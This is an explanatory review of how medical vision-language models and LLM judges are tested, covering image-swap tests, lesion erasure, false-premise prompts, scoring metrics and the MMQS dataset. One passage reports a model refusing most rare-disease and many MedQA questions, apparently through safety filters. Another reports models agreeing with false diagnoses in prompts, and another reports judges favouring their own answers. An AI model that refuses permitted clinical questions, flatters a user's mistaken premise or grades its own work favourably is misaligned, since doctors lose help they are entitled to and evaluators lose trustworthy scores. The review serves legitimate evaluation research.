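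Noise can't explain the large drops, even with only 40 questions. Gu and colleagues take them as evidence that the models rely on learned links between images and answers instead of interpreting the images. But if GPT-5 had simply repeated its old answers, it would have scored at most 17%, because 83% of those answers had been right for the old images and were now wrong. It scored 51.7%, so it must have used the new image in many cases.

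The new images may have been harder to read, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers found them with Google Image Search and checked them by hand. In one printed example, they replaced a scan of a brain malformation with an image of a cerebral aneurysm, and all five models answered "Paget disease", a bone disorder. A confusing image seems a likelier explanation for this than the models repeating the old answer. In the nine printed swaps, GPT-5 gave the new correct answer five times, repeated the old answer twice and chose another disease twice. The models could also have scored higher on the original images because they had memorized the questions.

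*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* provides clearer evidence that models keep answers they should change. The researchers asked yes/no questions, then swapped each X-ray for one with the opposite label, which reversed the correct answer. Four of the eight open-weight systems used the image but still kept about half of their originally correct answers after the swap.

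A written report can almost completely override the image. *ModaLens* (2026) gave models a report along with an image. Replacing the image with another from the same patient changed only about 1.7% of answers, even though the prompt described the report as historical. The correct rate of change is probably higher, though below 100%, because many of the paired images may have supported the same answer.

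### Why a fluent explanation proves little

In the sixth test, Gu and colleagues asked models to reason step by step in writing on about 100 questions from NEJM and VQA-RAD. Accuracy fell for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. The researchers also read the models' explanations. Some right answers came with descriptions of findings that weren't in the image, and when a model misread an image at the start, its later steps often built on the mistake. The researchers give examples but no counts, so we don't know how common these failures were.

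Doctors had found similar problems in an older model, GPT-4V. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, which used 207 NEJM questions, the model sometimes chose the right answer while misinterpreting the case, and its descriptions of the images were wrong more than 20% of the time.

A model can describe an image it never received (a mirage) because it has learned from medical text which findings accompany which diagnoses. Once it has chosen "complete heart block", it can describe a slow heartbeat with the upper and lower chambers out of step. GPT-5-mini did almost exactly this in the Italian study when it had only a blank placeholder, and its diagnosis was right. Gemini 2.0 invented a bright signal on a missing brain scan and used it to justify a wrong answer.

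An accurate description doesn't prove that the model used the image to choose its answer. For example, it may describe a swollen tonsil correctly but pick "swollen tonsil" because of the patient's message. Zhao and colleagues, whose brain-scan model Neuro-VL writes out its findings before answering, say that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A better check is to change the image and see whether the described findings and the answer also change.

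Reading only the end of an explanation can also mislead. *MedBench v5* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) put models under stress partway through a clinical task. The models got worse at detecting contradictions and updating a diagnosis, but the evidence they cited at the end could still look sound.

### What each benchmark tests

Gu and colleagues also asked three board-certified clinicians to rate the benchmarks on ten properties, including how many steps of reasoning a task needs, how much visual detail it needs, and whether the text alone is enough. They rated each property on a three-point scale. Agreement between the clinicians (kappa) ranged from 0.67 for visual detail to 0.90 for whether the text was enough, but these figures are imprecise because there were at most nine benchmarks to rate.

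The clinicians rated NEJM high on both reasoning and visual difficulty. They judged JAMA to need a lot of reasoning but to be mostly solvable from the text, which fits the small drops in the first test. VQA-RAD and PMC-VQA depend on the image but need little reasoning, and OmniMedVQA needs little of either. A high JAMA score is therefore weak evidence that a model can help a hospital read scans. Averaging scores across these benchmarks would hide these differences.

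The paper itself averages the first five tests into one "robustness score", which is hard to interpret. A model loses points on the first test if its accuracy falls when the image is removed, and on the second if its accuracy stays above chance without the image. A model that relies on the image as it should would therefore do badly on the first test and well on the second.

### Erasing only the lesion

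Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating this test on late-2026 models, using a more careful method than swapping whole images. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, they used software to paint over a lesion, such as a polyp or a brain tumor, and asked a yes/no question about the edited image. As a control, they painted over an area of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. A model that uses the image should stop reporting the lesion after the erasure but not after the control edit.

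They measure this with an evidence sensitivity gap:

gap = P(denied | lesion erased) − P(denied | control edit)

"Denied" means the model answered "absent" or referred the case to a doctor. If a model denies the lesion in 60% of the erased images and 12% of the control images, its gap is 0.48. A model that always gives the same answer has a gap of 0, as does one that answers "absent" whenever it detects an edit.

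| Model | Correct on images with a lesion | Still reported the finding after erasure | Evidence sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 0.470 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 0.342 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 0.269 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 67.4% | 54.3% | 0.283 |

The top four models in the study have nearly equal accuracy on unaltered images, but they differ by 20 percentage points in how often they report a lesion that has been erased. When given a blank gray image, none of the study's nine commercial models reported a finding, and all asked for a better image. This is a big change from the 2025 models that described images they had not been given, although the models in this study had explicit permission to ask for a better image.

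Editing doesn't always remove a lesion completely. Two specialists who didn't know which images had been edited looked at 36 erasures and still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 images they accepted as free of the finding, the nine models still reported it 43.3% of the time (95% interval 31.7% to 56.1%). Incomplete erasure therefore doesn't fully explain why models report erased lesions, though 20 images are too few to measure the rate precisely. Cautious instructions and more reasoning didn't solve the problem. On a subset of 150 cases, three leading models reported between 37% and 66% of erased lesions under every prompt and setting tried.

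### Training models to respond to the evidence

Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images edited in this way. It reported a lesion in only 9.6% of the images where one had been erased and was right on 84.9% of the images with lesions, for a gap of 0.758. But on unedited pairs of frames from the same colonoscopy, one with a polyp and one without, its gap was 0.243, no better than before training. What it had learned from edited images didn't carry over to real ones. A later version was also trained on unedited images, and its gap was 0.612 on colonoscopies from a hospital not represented in its training data.

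In July 2026, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* introduced a model called CORAL. For each training question, the researchers found a similar-looking image with a different correct answer. CORAL earned one point for a correct answer and an extra half point if its answer changed when the image did. A model that ignores the image misses the half point, but a model can also earn it by switching from one wrong answer to another.

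CORAL's accuracy was 6.7 points higher than the original model's on 400 questions, with a 95% interval of 0.75 to 12.5. The share of questions it got wrong with the real image but right with a scrambled one fell from 14% to 6%. However, it gave the same answer for the real and scrambled images 70% of the time, up from 52% before training, which the researchers report as an unfavorable result. Its accuracy on blank images rose by 7.5 points, about as much as on real ones, so most of the improvement probably didn't come from reading the images better.

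### Questions that assume something false

Researchers can also leave the image alone and change what the question assumes. *Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProbMed, a benchmark of 57,132 yes/no questions on 6,303 images. It pairs each question about a real finding with one about an invented finding or location. For example, a question about a lesion in the right temporal lobe of the brain would be paired with one about a lesion in the right thalamus. A model gets credit only if it answers "yes" to the real one and "no" to the invented one.

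GPT-4o answered 76.3% of the individual questions correctly but got both questions right in only 55.6% of the pairs. Most of this drop comes from requiring two correct answers instead of one. A model with an independent 76.3% chance of answering each question correctly would get both right 58.2% of the time (0.763²).

GPT-4o scored below chance on two specific kinds of question. It got 29.3% of the pairs about findings right and 24.1% of the pairs about location, against random baselines of 35.7% and 36.5%. A model that tends to answer "yes" can score below chance because always answering "yes" gets no pairs right. The older LLaVA-v1 scored 0.35% on findings, which is consistent with that tendency. Some invented findings may also have been present in the images, since ProbMed drew many of its labels from figure captions, which don't mention everything in an image. Two experts judged 97.8%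 of a sample of 1,090 questions and answers correct. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier.

In a more recent test, Zhao and colleagues gave Neuro-VL and GPT-5.4 brain scans with prompts containing false assumptions that a hurried doctor might make. The prompts for normal scans assumed disease, and those for scans of tumors or strokes named the wrong diagnosis or location. The figures show how often each model still interpreted the scans correctly.

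| Scan and prompt | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, neutral request | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Normal, disease assumed | 95.6% | 64.1% |
| Normal, disease and location assumed | 97.3% | 51.4% |
| Tumor or stroke, correct diagnosis given | 95.1% | 99.6% |
| Tumor or stroke, wrong diagnosis given | 90.2% | 44.5% |
| Tumor or stroke, correct location given | 100% | 100% |
| Tumor or stroke, wrong location given | 91.5% | 57.7% |

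GPT-5.4 scored 99.6%, higher than Neuro-VL's 95.1%, but its score fell by 55 points when the prompt named the wrong diagnosis. Much of that 99.6% must have come from agreeing with the prompt. Misleading background about symptoms or earlier scans, followed by a neutral request, lowered the score less, and GPT-5.4 still got the diagnosis right in 70% to 86% of the cases. In one failure, it described a collection resembling an infection on a normal MRI when the prompt stated that the patient had a fever.

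Neuro-VL's developers had noticed earlier versions agreeing with false assumptions, so they paired questions written for one patient's scan with a different patient's report and trained the model to correct the mismatch. The comparison shows that such training can reduce this weakness, but not whether a specialist model would resist false assumptions without it, or how models newer than GPT-5.4 would perform.

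### Confidence and declining to answer

A doctor could live with some unstable answers if the model's confidence showed which ones to doubt. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort N answers into groups by confidence and average the mismatch, weighted by the number of answers n in each group:

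expected calibration error = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 50 questions with 80% confidence and gets 40 right. Its calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, is 0. If it gets only 25 right without the images but is just as confident, its calibration error is 0.30.

Good calibration doesn't prove that a model used the image. Vu and Balloccu (2026), in *Prompts Without Evidence*, asked small models to distinguish people with depression from healthy people using their clinical records. When the prompt mentioned that an MRI was available, without supplying one, one model's calibration error fell from 0.376 to 0.164. Adding the actual scan and brain measurements lowered it only slightly more, to 0.155. The mention made the model more likely to answer "depression" for patients and healthy people alike, which happened to bring its confidence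 closer to its accuracy. This confidence came from the probabilities the model assigned to the two labels. A percentage that a model writes in its answer may behave differently.

A model's confidence also doesn't reliably show which answers are based on the right evidence. In the chest X-ray study, models were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the area a radiologist had marked than when it didn't.

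A model should decline to answer when it can't determine the answer, but most benchmarks discourage this. Under plain accuracy, declining scores 0, while a random guess among five options averages 0.2 points. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses w points, a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − w(1 − p) from answering, so it should answer only if p is greater than w / (1 + w). A penalty of one point sets this threshold at 50%, and a penalty of four points sets it at 80%. Choosing the penalty is a clinical decision because a missed cancer does more harm than an unnecessary referral.

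Deducting a point for each wrong answer can reverse the ranking of two models. On the 175 questions that needed an image, GPT-5 got 66 right without one, and GPT-4o got 6. With the penalty, GPT-5 would score 66 − 109 = −43 if it answered the rest incorrectly, while GPT-4o would score +6 if it declined to answer the rest.

If only answered questions count, a model can raise its score by avoiding difficult ones. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports scores with and without refusals. Claude Fable 5 refused 222 of the 1,273 text questions in MedQA. It scored 79.7% with refusals counted as wrong and 96.6% on the questions it answered. On RareBench, a test of rare disease diagnosis, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, so its accuracy on the seven it answered is almost meaningless.

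These refusals don't seem to reflect uncertainty. The other three models in the study had all correctly answered 83% of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 missed or refused. Most of the refusals that Okonkwo and colleagues examined were blocks that returned no text, which suggests a safety filter, although they couldn't confirm the cause. A refusal unrelated to uncertainty doesn't help a doctor decide which answers to trust. Benchmarks should therefore report correct, wrong and declined answers separately, along with any reason the model gives for declining.

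## Scoring answers written in free text

Most of the tests so far used yes/no or multiple-choice questions. Free text is harder to score, because many wordings can be right and a single word such as "no" or "left" can turn a good answer into a dangerous one.

### Counting shared words

ROUGE is a family of scores that measure how much wording an answer shares with a reference. The simplest, ROUGE-1, applies the F1 formula used for the skin annotators, 2*m* / (*a* + *b*), to single words, where *m* is the number of shared words and *a* and *b* are the word counts of the two texts.

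Suppose a radiologist wrote "no evidence of pneumothorax" and two models restate it:

| Model's answer | Correct? | Shared words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| evidence of pneumothorax | No | 3 | 2 × 3 / (3 + 4) = 0.86 |
| no air around the lung | Yes | 1 | 2 × 1 / (5 + 4) = 0.22 |

The first answer reports an emergency that the patient doesn't have, and it scores almost four times as high as the correct one.

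Matching longer phrases doesn't help. ROUGE-2 counts shared two-word phrases, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. BLEU, a machine translation metric, measures the share of the answer's one- to four-word phrases that appear in the reference and lowers the score if the answer is too short. Every phrase in "evidence of pneumothorax" appears in the reference, so the answer loses points only for its length and scores 0.72. The correct paraphrase shares no two-word phrase with the reference, so its BLEU score is 0 unless the software adds a small correction.

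A second reference answer would fix half the problem. If another doctor had written "no air around the lung", the paraphrase would get full marks, but the wrong answer would still get 0.86 because it resembles the first reference.

### Comparing meanings

BERTScore compares words by similarity instead of requiring exact matches. A language model turns each word into a vector that depends on its context, and BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text. The average similarity for the answer's words gives precision, the average for the reference's words gives recall, and the two are combined into an F1 score. "Collapsed lung" can therefore get credit for matching "pneumothorax". But the score may also reward plausible false statements, according to the review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*. In the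 example above, all three words of the wrong answer have a near-perfect match, and only the reference's "no" lacks one.

BLEURT is a language model trained to predict people's ratings of text, mostly translations. It can in principle learn that a missing "no" matters, but its training did not cover what matters to radiologists.

### Comparing findings

Radiology has its own scores, which compare the findings in two reports. CheXbert is a program that labels a chest X-ray report for 14 observations, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. CheXbert F1 measures how well the labels of two reports match. It should catch the missing "no", because pneumothorax is one of the 14. But the labels don't record side or size, so a small effusion on the left and a large one on the right get the same label.

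RadGraph F1 keeps more detail. As *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* explains, software turns each report into a graph whose nodes are findings and body parts and whose edges are the relations between them. The score is the average of two F1 scores, one for the nodes and one for the edges. A node matches only if both its text and its label agree with the reference, and the label includes whether a finding is present or absent. If the reference report rules out pneumothorax, "evidence of pneumothorax" gets no credit because the label is wrong, and "no air around the lung" gets none because the words don't match.

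RadCliQ combines several of these scores, with weights chosen to predict how many errors radiologists would find. Its components are BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and the similarity of CheXbert's vectors, according to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*.

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, took a different approach and had a language model read both reports and list the differences. This is an example of a model judge, a language model that grades the output of another model. GREEN's judge has about 7 billion parameters and learned from 100,000 pairs of reports that GPT-4 had analyzed. It counts the findings that match and sorts errors into six types: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference doesn't make, and a missing comparison. It also decides which errors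 are clinically significant. Then

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

A report that matches three findings and makes one significant error scores 3 / 4 = 0.75. If nothing matches, the score is 0.

To check these scores, researchers often use Kendall's tau. It takes every pair of reports and subtracts the share that the score and the experts rank in opposite orders from the share they rank in the same order. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.4 means that they agree on 70% of pairs. Ostmeier and colleagues compared the scores with the number of errors that six radiologists had found in the 200 reports of a dataset called ReXVal:

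| Score | Kendall's tau (size) |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 |
| GREEN | 0.63 |

GREEN ranks first, but its lead over RadCliQ and RadGraph F1 is within the margin of error. Simple word overlap also does surprisingly well, possibly because ReXVal's candidate reports were existing ones that metrics such as BERTScore had retrieved as close matches. The radiologists also disagreed about how many errors there were and which ones mattered, so *ReEvalMed* (2025) argues that a high correlation with their counts isn't enough to show that a score is reliable.

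The word-overlap scores did much worse on a newer set of chest X-ray reports. In *RadEval* (2025), ROUGE, BLEU, BERTScore and RadGraph F1 had no significant overall relation to the number of clinically significant errors, but GREEN and RadCliQ tracked it. CheXbert's score was higher for reports with more errors, possibly because reports that mention more findings have more chances both to match the reference report and to contain errors.

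### What MORQA found

*MORQA* (Yim and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of automatic scores with experts' ratings for answers to patients' questions. Its 889 queries come from four collections. The 354 from DermaVQA and WoundcareVQA include photographs of skin problems and wounds, respectively, and exist in both English and Chinese. Another 40 are English health questions from LiveQA, and 495 are Chinese questions from MedDialog.

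More than half of the queries have a single reference answer, although the paper describes its datasets as having between two and more than four per query. MedDialog has one reference answer per query, and LiveQA has 62 for its 40 questions. The paper's description is true of the queries with photographs, which have two or three doctors' answers for wounds and an average of almost nine for skin.

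GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Chat generated the rated answers, except in LiveQA, which already had answers from older systems. Two dermatologists rated the English skin answers, and a surgeon and an emergency doctor shared the English wound answers. They scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on six qualities, including factual accuracy, completeness and overall quality. One person with a Chinese medical degree but no residency training rated the Chinese answers. The 16,041 expert judgments include a separate judgment for each quality and rater, so they cover about 3,800 answers.

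Yim and colleagues then calculated three standard correlation coefficients between each automatic score and the experts' overall ratings. These are the averages for English:

| Score | DermaVQA | WoundcareVQA | LiveQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| BLEU | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| BERTScore | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| BLEURT | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Prometheus 2, a judge model | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
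| DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

ROUGE-1 is almost useless here, but even the best judges are only moderately good. On DermaVQA, Gemini's scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.42 with the dermatologists' ratings, so they account for about 18% of the variation in those ratings (0.42²). BLEURT, which dates from 2020, ties GPT-4o on DermaVQA but drops to 0.20 on wounds and 0.09 on LiveQA, while the three large judges stay between 0.34 and 0.43. The large judges' main advantage is their consistency across all three sets. Prometheus 2 lacks this consistency, although it was designed as a judge.

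The judges had no clear lead in Chinese, where the rater scored how well each answer agreed with the references. BERTScore reached 0.39 on DermaVQA's skin questions, compared with 0.38 for each of the large judges, and 0.36 on MedDialog, compared with about 0.30 for them. On wounds it reached only 0.12, compared with 0.39 for GPT-4o. Short answers, like those in DermaVQA and MedDialog, leave less room for paraphrase, and Yim and colleagues suggest that word-based scores do better on them.

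Judges disagree with experts partly because experts disagree with each other, and a judge cannot match two experts who give different answers. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), two physicians decided whether answers met specific criteria, such as mentioning a warning sign. They agreed on 75.6% of the criteria they had read in identical wording (kappa = 0.51).

### Newer judges

The models MORQA used as judges date from 2024, and companies have replaced them several times since. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), which covers 134 studies, found that LLM judges agreed moderately to strongly with experts in many settings, but agreement varied widely with the task, grading instructions and model. The results of the 2026 studies of medical images and reports are consistent with these findings.

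Automated judges agree with people most closely on narrow tasks. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), GPT-5 mini judged whether a model's answer was correct, given the image, the question and the reference answer. It agreed with a human on 96.5% of 200 free-text answers. The human was one of the paper's authors and not a clinician, so the figure mainly shows that the judge can recognize when two phrases mean the same thing. Yao and colleagues had two medical experts check 202 steps of models' reasoning about radiology cases. The experts' kappa with the study's automated judge ranged from 0.70 to 0.84, about the same as their kappa with each other (0.82).

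Grading a whole report is harder. Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, tested ten models as judges on 444 pairs of reports covering many body parts and types of scan. They used GREEN's instructions and their own, VERT, which also ask the judge for an overall accuracy score. With VERT, Claude Opus 4.6's scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.46 with the experts' ratings. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from early 2025, both had 0.45, while the larger and newer GPT-5 had 0.41.

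More reasoning didn't reliably help either. With GREEN's instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.45 at low reasoning effort but 0.20 at high effort. Bologna and colleagues had more success training a Qwen3 model on similar expert ratings. It scored 0.58, the best result in the study, but only 0.19 on a different set of chest X-ray reports. A hospital therefore can't assume that a judge validated on one kind of report will work on its own reports.

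Training a small judge model also helped with grading against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), judge models decided whether answers to Chinese medical questions met each criterion. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with physicians, GPT-5.1 scored 0.76, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.78, and the benchmark's own trained judge scored 0.83.

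The choice of agreement statistic can make a judge look much better or worse. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of real online consultations with images, reports a Gwet's AC1 of 0.81 to 0.83 between three judges and a panel of physicians. AC1 is an alternative to kappa that stays high when most ratings are the same. In *PathOPEN*, Naeem, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate whether yes/no questions about tissue images required the image. The judge matched the pathologists' ratings on 95.2% of items, and AC1 was 0.98, but kappa was −0.02. About 97% of the ratings were the top score, so a judge that always gave the top score would have done just as well.

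Wrong answers were harder to grade. Naeem and colleagues had pathologists and two judge models with access to the image rate how close each wrong answer came to being right. The judges' average kappas with the pathologists were 0.11 and 0.14. One judge, InternVL, rated 43% of the wrong answers as near misses, compared with 15% for the pathologists. Only one pathologist rated each item, so we don't know how well two pathologists would have agreed. Even so, a judge that rates so many wrong answers as nearly right is a poor choice for giving partial credit.

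### Preference for length and for their own answers

Model judges tend to reward long answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking. These were text questions, and the longer answers may also have been more complete. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) controls for completeness by giving judges that can process images two versions of the same answer, one of them padded without changing its meaning, and many judges still preferred the padded version.

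The size of the length bias varies. In *MeditronFO* (2026), which compares medical language models, the correlation between answer length and the judges' preference was only 0.13 to 0.14. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most judges favored longer answers but Claude Sonnet 4 favored concise ones, so the choice of judge can change which style of answer is preferred.

Judges also favor their own answers. Ansari and colleagues measured this by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer:

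bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is 3 places. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cancels out. All eight models favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. A benchmark that used it as the only judge would have made it look like one of the best models instead of an average one.

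Claude Opus 5's bias of 0.97 was nearly as large as it could have been, though it looks modest. The other judges already placed its answers second on average, and it placed them first almost every time. The measure therefore can't be used to identify the most biased judge. It also can't be used to determine who is right, because Ansari and colleagues had not finished their comparison with physicians.

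The models showed this bias without seeing the authors' names, so hiding the names doesn't solve the problem. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the bias fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the grading criteria made almost no difference. The judges probably respond to a familiar style or to the kinds of evidence they would have chosen.

MORQA showed a similar pattern. Yim and colleagues took one doctor's answer to each wound question and scored it against the other doctors' answers. GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave the doctors' answers an average of 0.55 and its own answers 0.61. In Chinese, the averages were 0.66 and 0.78. Human experts preferred the doctors' answers and accepted nearly all of them, but gave GPT-4o's answers 0.86 in English and 0.66 in Chinese. Self-preference is probably only part of the reason GPT-4o scored its own answers higher, because BLEU and ROUGE-L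 also favored them. Its answers also had three references to match, while the doctors' had two.

The simplest precaution is to use judges from companies whose models aren't being tested, or a panel from several companies, as Ansari and colleagues recommend. *JHealthBench-L* takes a less demanding approach and also reports a model's rank under a second judge when the model and the first judge come from the same developer.

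### Omissions and unseen images

Omissions are harder for a judge to notice than false statements, because the judge has to keep track of everything the answer should have said. Bologna and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 insert one to three serious errors into correct reports. The judges found most of the false findings, but all of them undercounted the omissions when a report left out more than one finding. With GPT-4.1 mini as judge, the correlation between inserted and detected errors was about 0.9 for false findings and 0.75 for missing ones.

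MORQA reports a similar result. On English skin questions, the three large judges' scores correlated with the dermatologists' at 0.32 to 0.39 for factual accuracy, but only 0.17 to 0.23 for completeness. This is a serious weakness in medicine, where an entirely accurate answer can still fail to tell the patient to go to the hospital.

Many judges score answers without the image. For example, the judge in *ClinFusion* (2026) receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and accepts anything that means the same as the reference or is a valid alternative interpretation. Suppose the reference for the throat photograph is "The left tonsil is swollen", and a model adds that the uvula is pushed to the right. That would be an important sign of an abscess, but the model may have invented it. A judge without the photograph can't check, so it has to ignore the addition or guess.

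A judge that rejects a correct paraphrase makes a model look worse than it is, while one that accepts a wrong answer makes it look better. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) therefore prioritizes avoiding wrongly accepted answers when it checks its judge against an expert. This is sensible for a safety test, although it could penalize models that phrase correct answers unusually.

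Showing the judge the image isn't enough. Yim and colleagues varied the number of reference answers the judges received. Without any references, the judges had to rely on the patient's question and the photographs:

| Judge and dataset | Three references | One reference | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, WoundcareVQA | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, WoundcareVQA | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
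| GPT-4o, DermaVQA | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, DermaVQA | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

The judges depended heavily on having at least one doctor's answer. Additional reference answers helped them score responses about wounds but not about skin, perhaps because the skin references came from many sources and sometimes disagreed. The judges were 2024 models, and newer ones may read photographs better. But a judge that can't read an image reliably will have trouble scoring an answer from another model that has misread it, especially if both make the same mistake.

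### What a correlation hides

A correlation summarizes agreement over all answers, so it barely reflects errors on the few that could kill someone. For example, experts might score 1,000 answers, giving 495 full marks, 495 half marks, and 10 zero because those ten tell patients with an emergency to stay at home. A judge that agreed with the experts on the other 990 but gave the ten dangerous answers full marks would still have a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the experts, more than twice that of any large judge in MORQA.

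A second judge gives the ten dangerous answers zero and randomly gives the rest full or half marks. It catches every emergency, but its correlation is about 0.08. The first judge is far more useful for choosing the better of two well-behaved models, and the second for deciding whether a model is safe to use.

Ordinary validation samples are too small to reveal the difference. If one answer in a hundred is dangerous, 200 rated answers will contain about two. Less common types of error present the same problem. When Bologna and colleagues compared error counts on chest X-ray reports, the correlations with radiologists' counts were 0.52 to 0.59 for false and missing findings, which are common, but 0.26 to 0.47 for rarer types such as a wrong location or severity.

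A single report's score can also hide a severe error. If a report matches nine normal findings and misses a pneumothorax, its GREEN score is 9 / 10 = 0.90. It would score the same if it had instead missed a small effusion that the judge also counted as significant. *CRIMSON* (2026) weights errors by severity, and its weighted error count agreed better with the ReXVal radiologists than a plain count did. But in the broader test by Bologna and colleagues, CRIMSON's overall score had correlations of 0.22 to 0.30, compared with 0.34 to 0.43 for GREEN.

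The severity of an error is hard to score, partly because radiologists disagree about it. For *RadMatch* (2026), a language model rewrote radiology reports and inserted errors that were all meant to be clinically significant. Two of four radiologists read each report, and the group logged 1,582 errors. They rated only 29% of these as significant, and they disagreed more about which errors were significant than about which existed.

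Inserting errors is the most direct way to test a judge on rare mistakes. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) does this for text answers by separately grading each original answer and a copy with an inserted fabrication, then comparing the results. If the fabrication violates no criterion in the rubric, a judge can follow the rubric perfectly and still give both versions the same score. For medical images, a useful test would alter correct answers by dropping a "no", swapping left for right, or deleting an urgent warning. Clinicians would confirm that each change matters, and the test would report the share of each kind of error that the judge catches.

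## Summarizing a patient's question together with a photograph

A question summary is also free text, so it has the same scoring problems as a free-text answer. Scoring also depends on the writer of the reference summary, who must combine the patient's text with the photograph and decide what the photograph adds.

Researchers first studied summarizing patients' questions from text alone. Ghosh and colleagues trace this task to MeQSum, a 2019 dataset for shortening health questions from the public. Entrants in a 2021 contest adapted general language models such as BART and PEGASUS. Another group rewarded its model during training for keeping the question's focus (its main medical topic) and type (such as whether the patient asks about causes or treatment). Text-only work continues with *FocusMed* (2025), which uses a language model to extract the question's focus, then selects summaries using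 several measures of quality. It reports the best scores so far on two standard datasets, with fewer fabrications.

Ghosh and colleagues added images to medical question summarization in 2023, with the MMQS (Multimodal Medical Question Summarization) dataset and a system called CLIPSyntel. The models they used, such as GPT-3.5, are now outdated, and a current vision-language model can take the photograph directly as input. But other researchers still use the dataset, and some build new datasets in a similar way.

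### From 226,395 forum questions to 3,015 samples

Ghosh and colleagues started with HealthCareMagic, a collection of patients' online questions to doctors, each with a short summary. They narrowed it down in three steps:

| Step | Samples left |
|---|---|
| Original collection | 226,395 |
| Remove duplicates | 225,872 |
| Keep questions that mention certain body parts | about 5,000 |
| Check each sample by hand | 3,015 |

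A doctor who co-wrote the paper helped choose 18 symptoms that are hard to describe in words, including mouth ulcers, swollen tonsils, eye redness, knee swelling and skin rashes. Software then searched for words such as "skin" and "eyes" in both the question and its summary. The researchers didn't search for the names of the symptoms because they wanted questions from patients who were unsure what was wrong. This was sensible, since these patients have the most to gain from sending a picture.

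The collection contained only text, so the researchers found pictures of the 18 symptoms through Bing's image search. Medical students led by a medical expert checked them.

The expert then rewrote 100 random samples. For example, if a patient described trouble near the tonsils but couldn't name it, the expert inferred swollen tonsils from the text, attached a picture of them, and added a sentence such as "Please see what happened to my tonsils in the image below" to the question. The expert then revised the reference summary to match. Medical students and graduates rewrote the other 2,915 samples, following the expert's guidelines. *Experience and Evidence are the eyes of an excellent summarizer!* (2023) describes a similar division of labor for medical conversations that include images. Clinicians summarized 100 of them, and three biology graduate students summarized the rest.

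The MMQS annotators reached a kappa of 0.78, but the paper doesn't explain what they were agreeing on. Kappa normally compares choices from a fixed list, and most of their work was rewriting text. If they were choosing among the 18 symptoms, 0.78 would be fairly good evidence that they labeled the questions consistently, but it would not measure the quality of the summaries.

The 18 categories also range in size from 1,046 samples in the largest to 15 in each of the two smallest, so an average score over the whole dataset is a poor measure of performance on the rare ones.

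### The photograph shows someone else

The main weakness of MMQS is that an annotator, not the patient, supplied each photograph. The annotator read the patient's message, inferred what the patient had, and attached a picture that fit. The picture therefore contains no evidence about the patient beyond the annotator's guess.

Suppose the patient with the sore throat had written to HealthCareMagic without attaching her photograph. An annotator would probably have inferred that she had a swollen tonsil and attached a picture of someone else's throat. The swelling in that picture might be on the right or on both sides, so a model that described it accurately would be wrong about where the patient's swelling was.

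A real photograph is most valuable when it contradicts the patient's account, for example when someone complains of a mouth ulcer but the picture shows a swollen tonsil. In MMQS, the picture should always match the annotator's reading of the text. If the annotator misread the text, the picture and the reference summary will both repeat the mistake.
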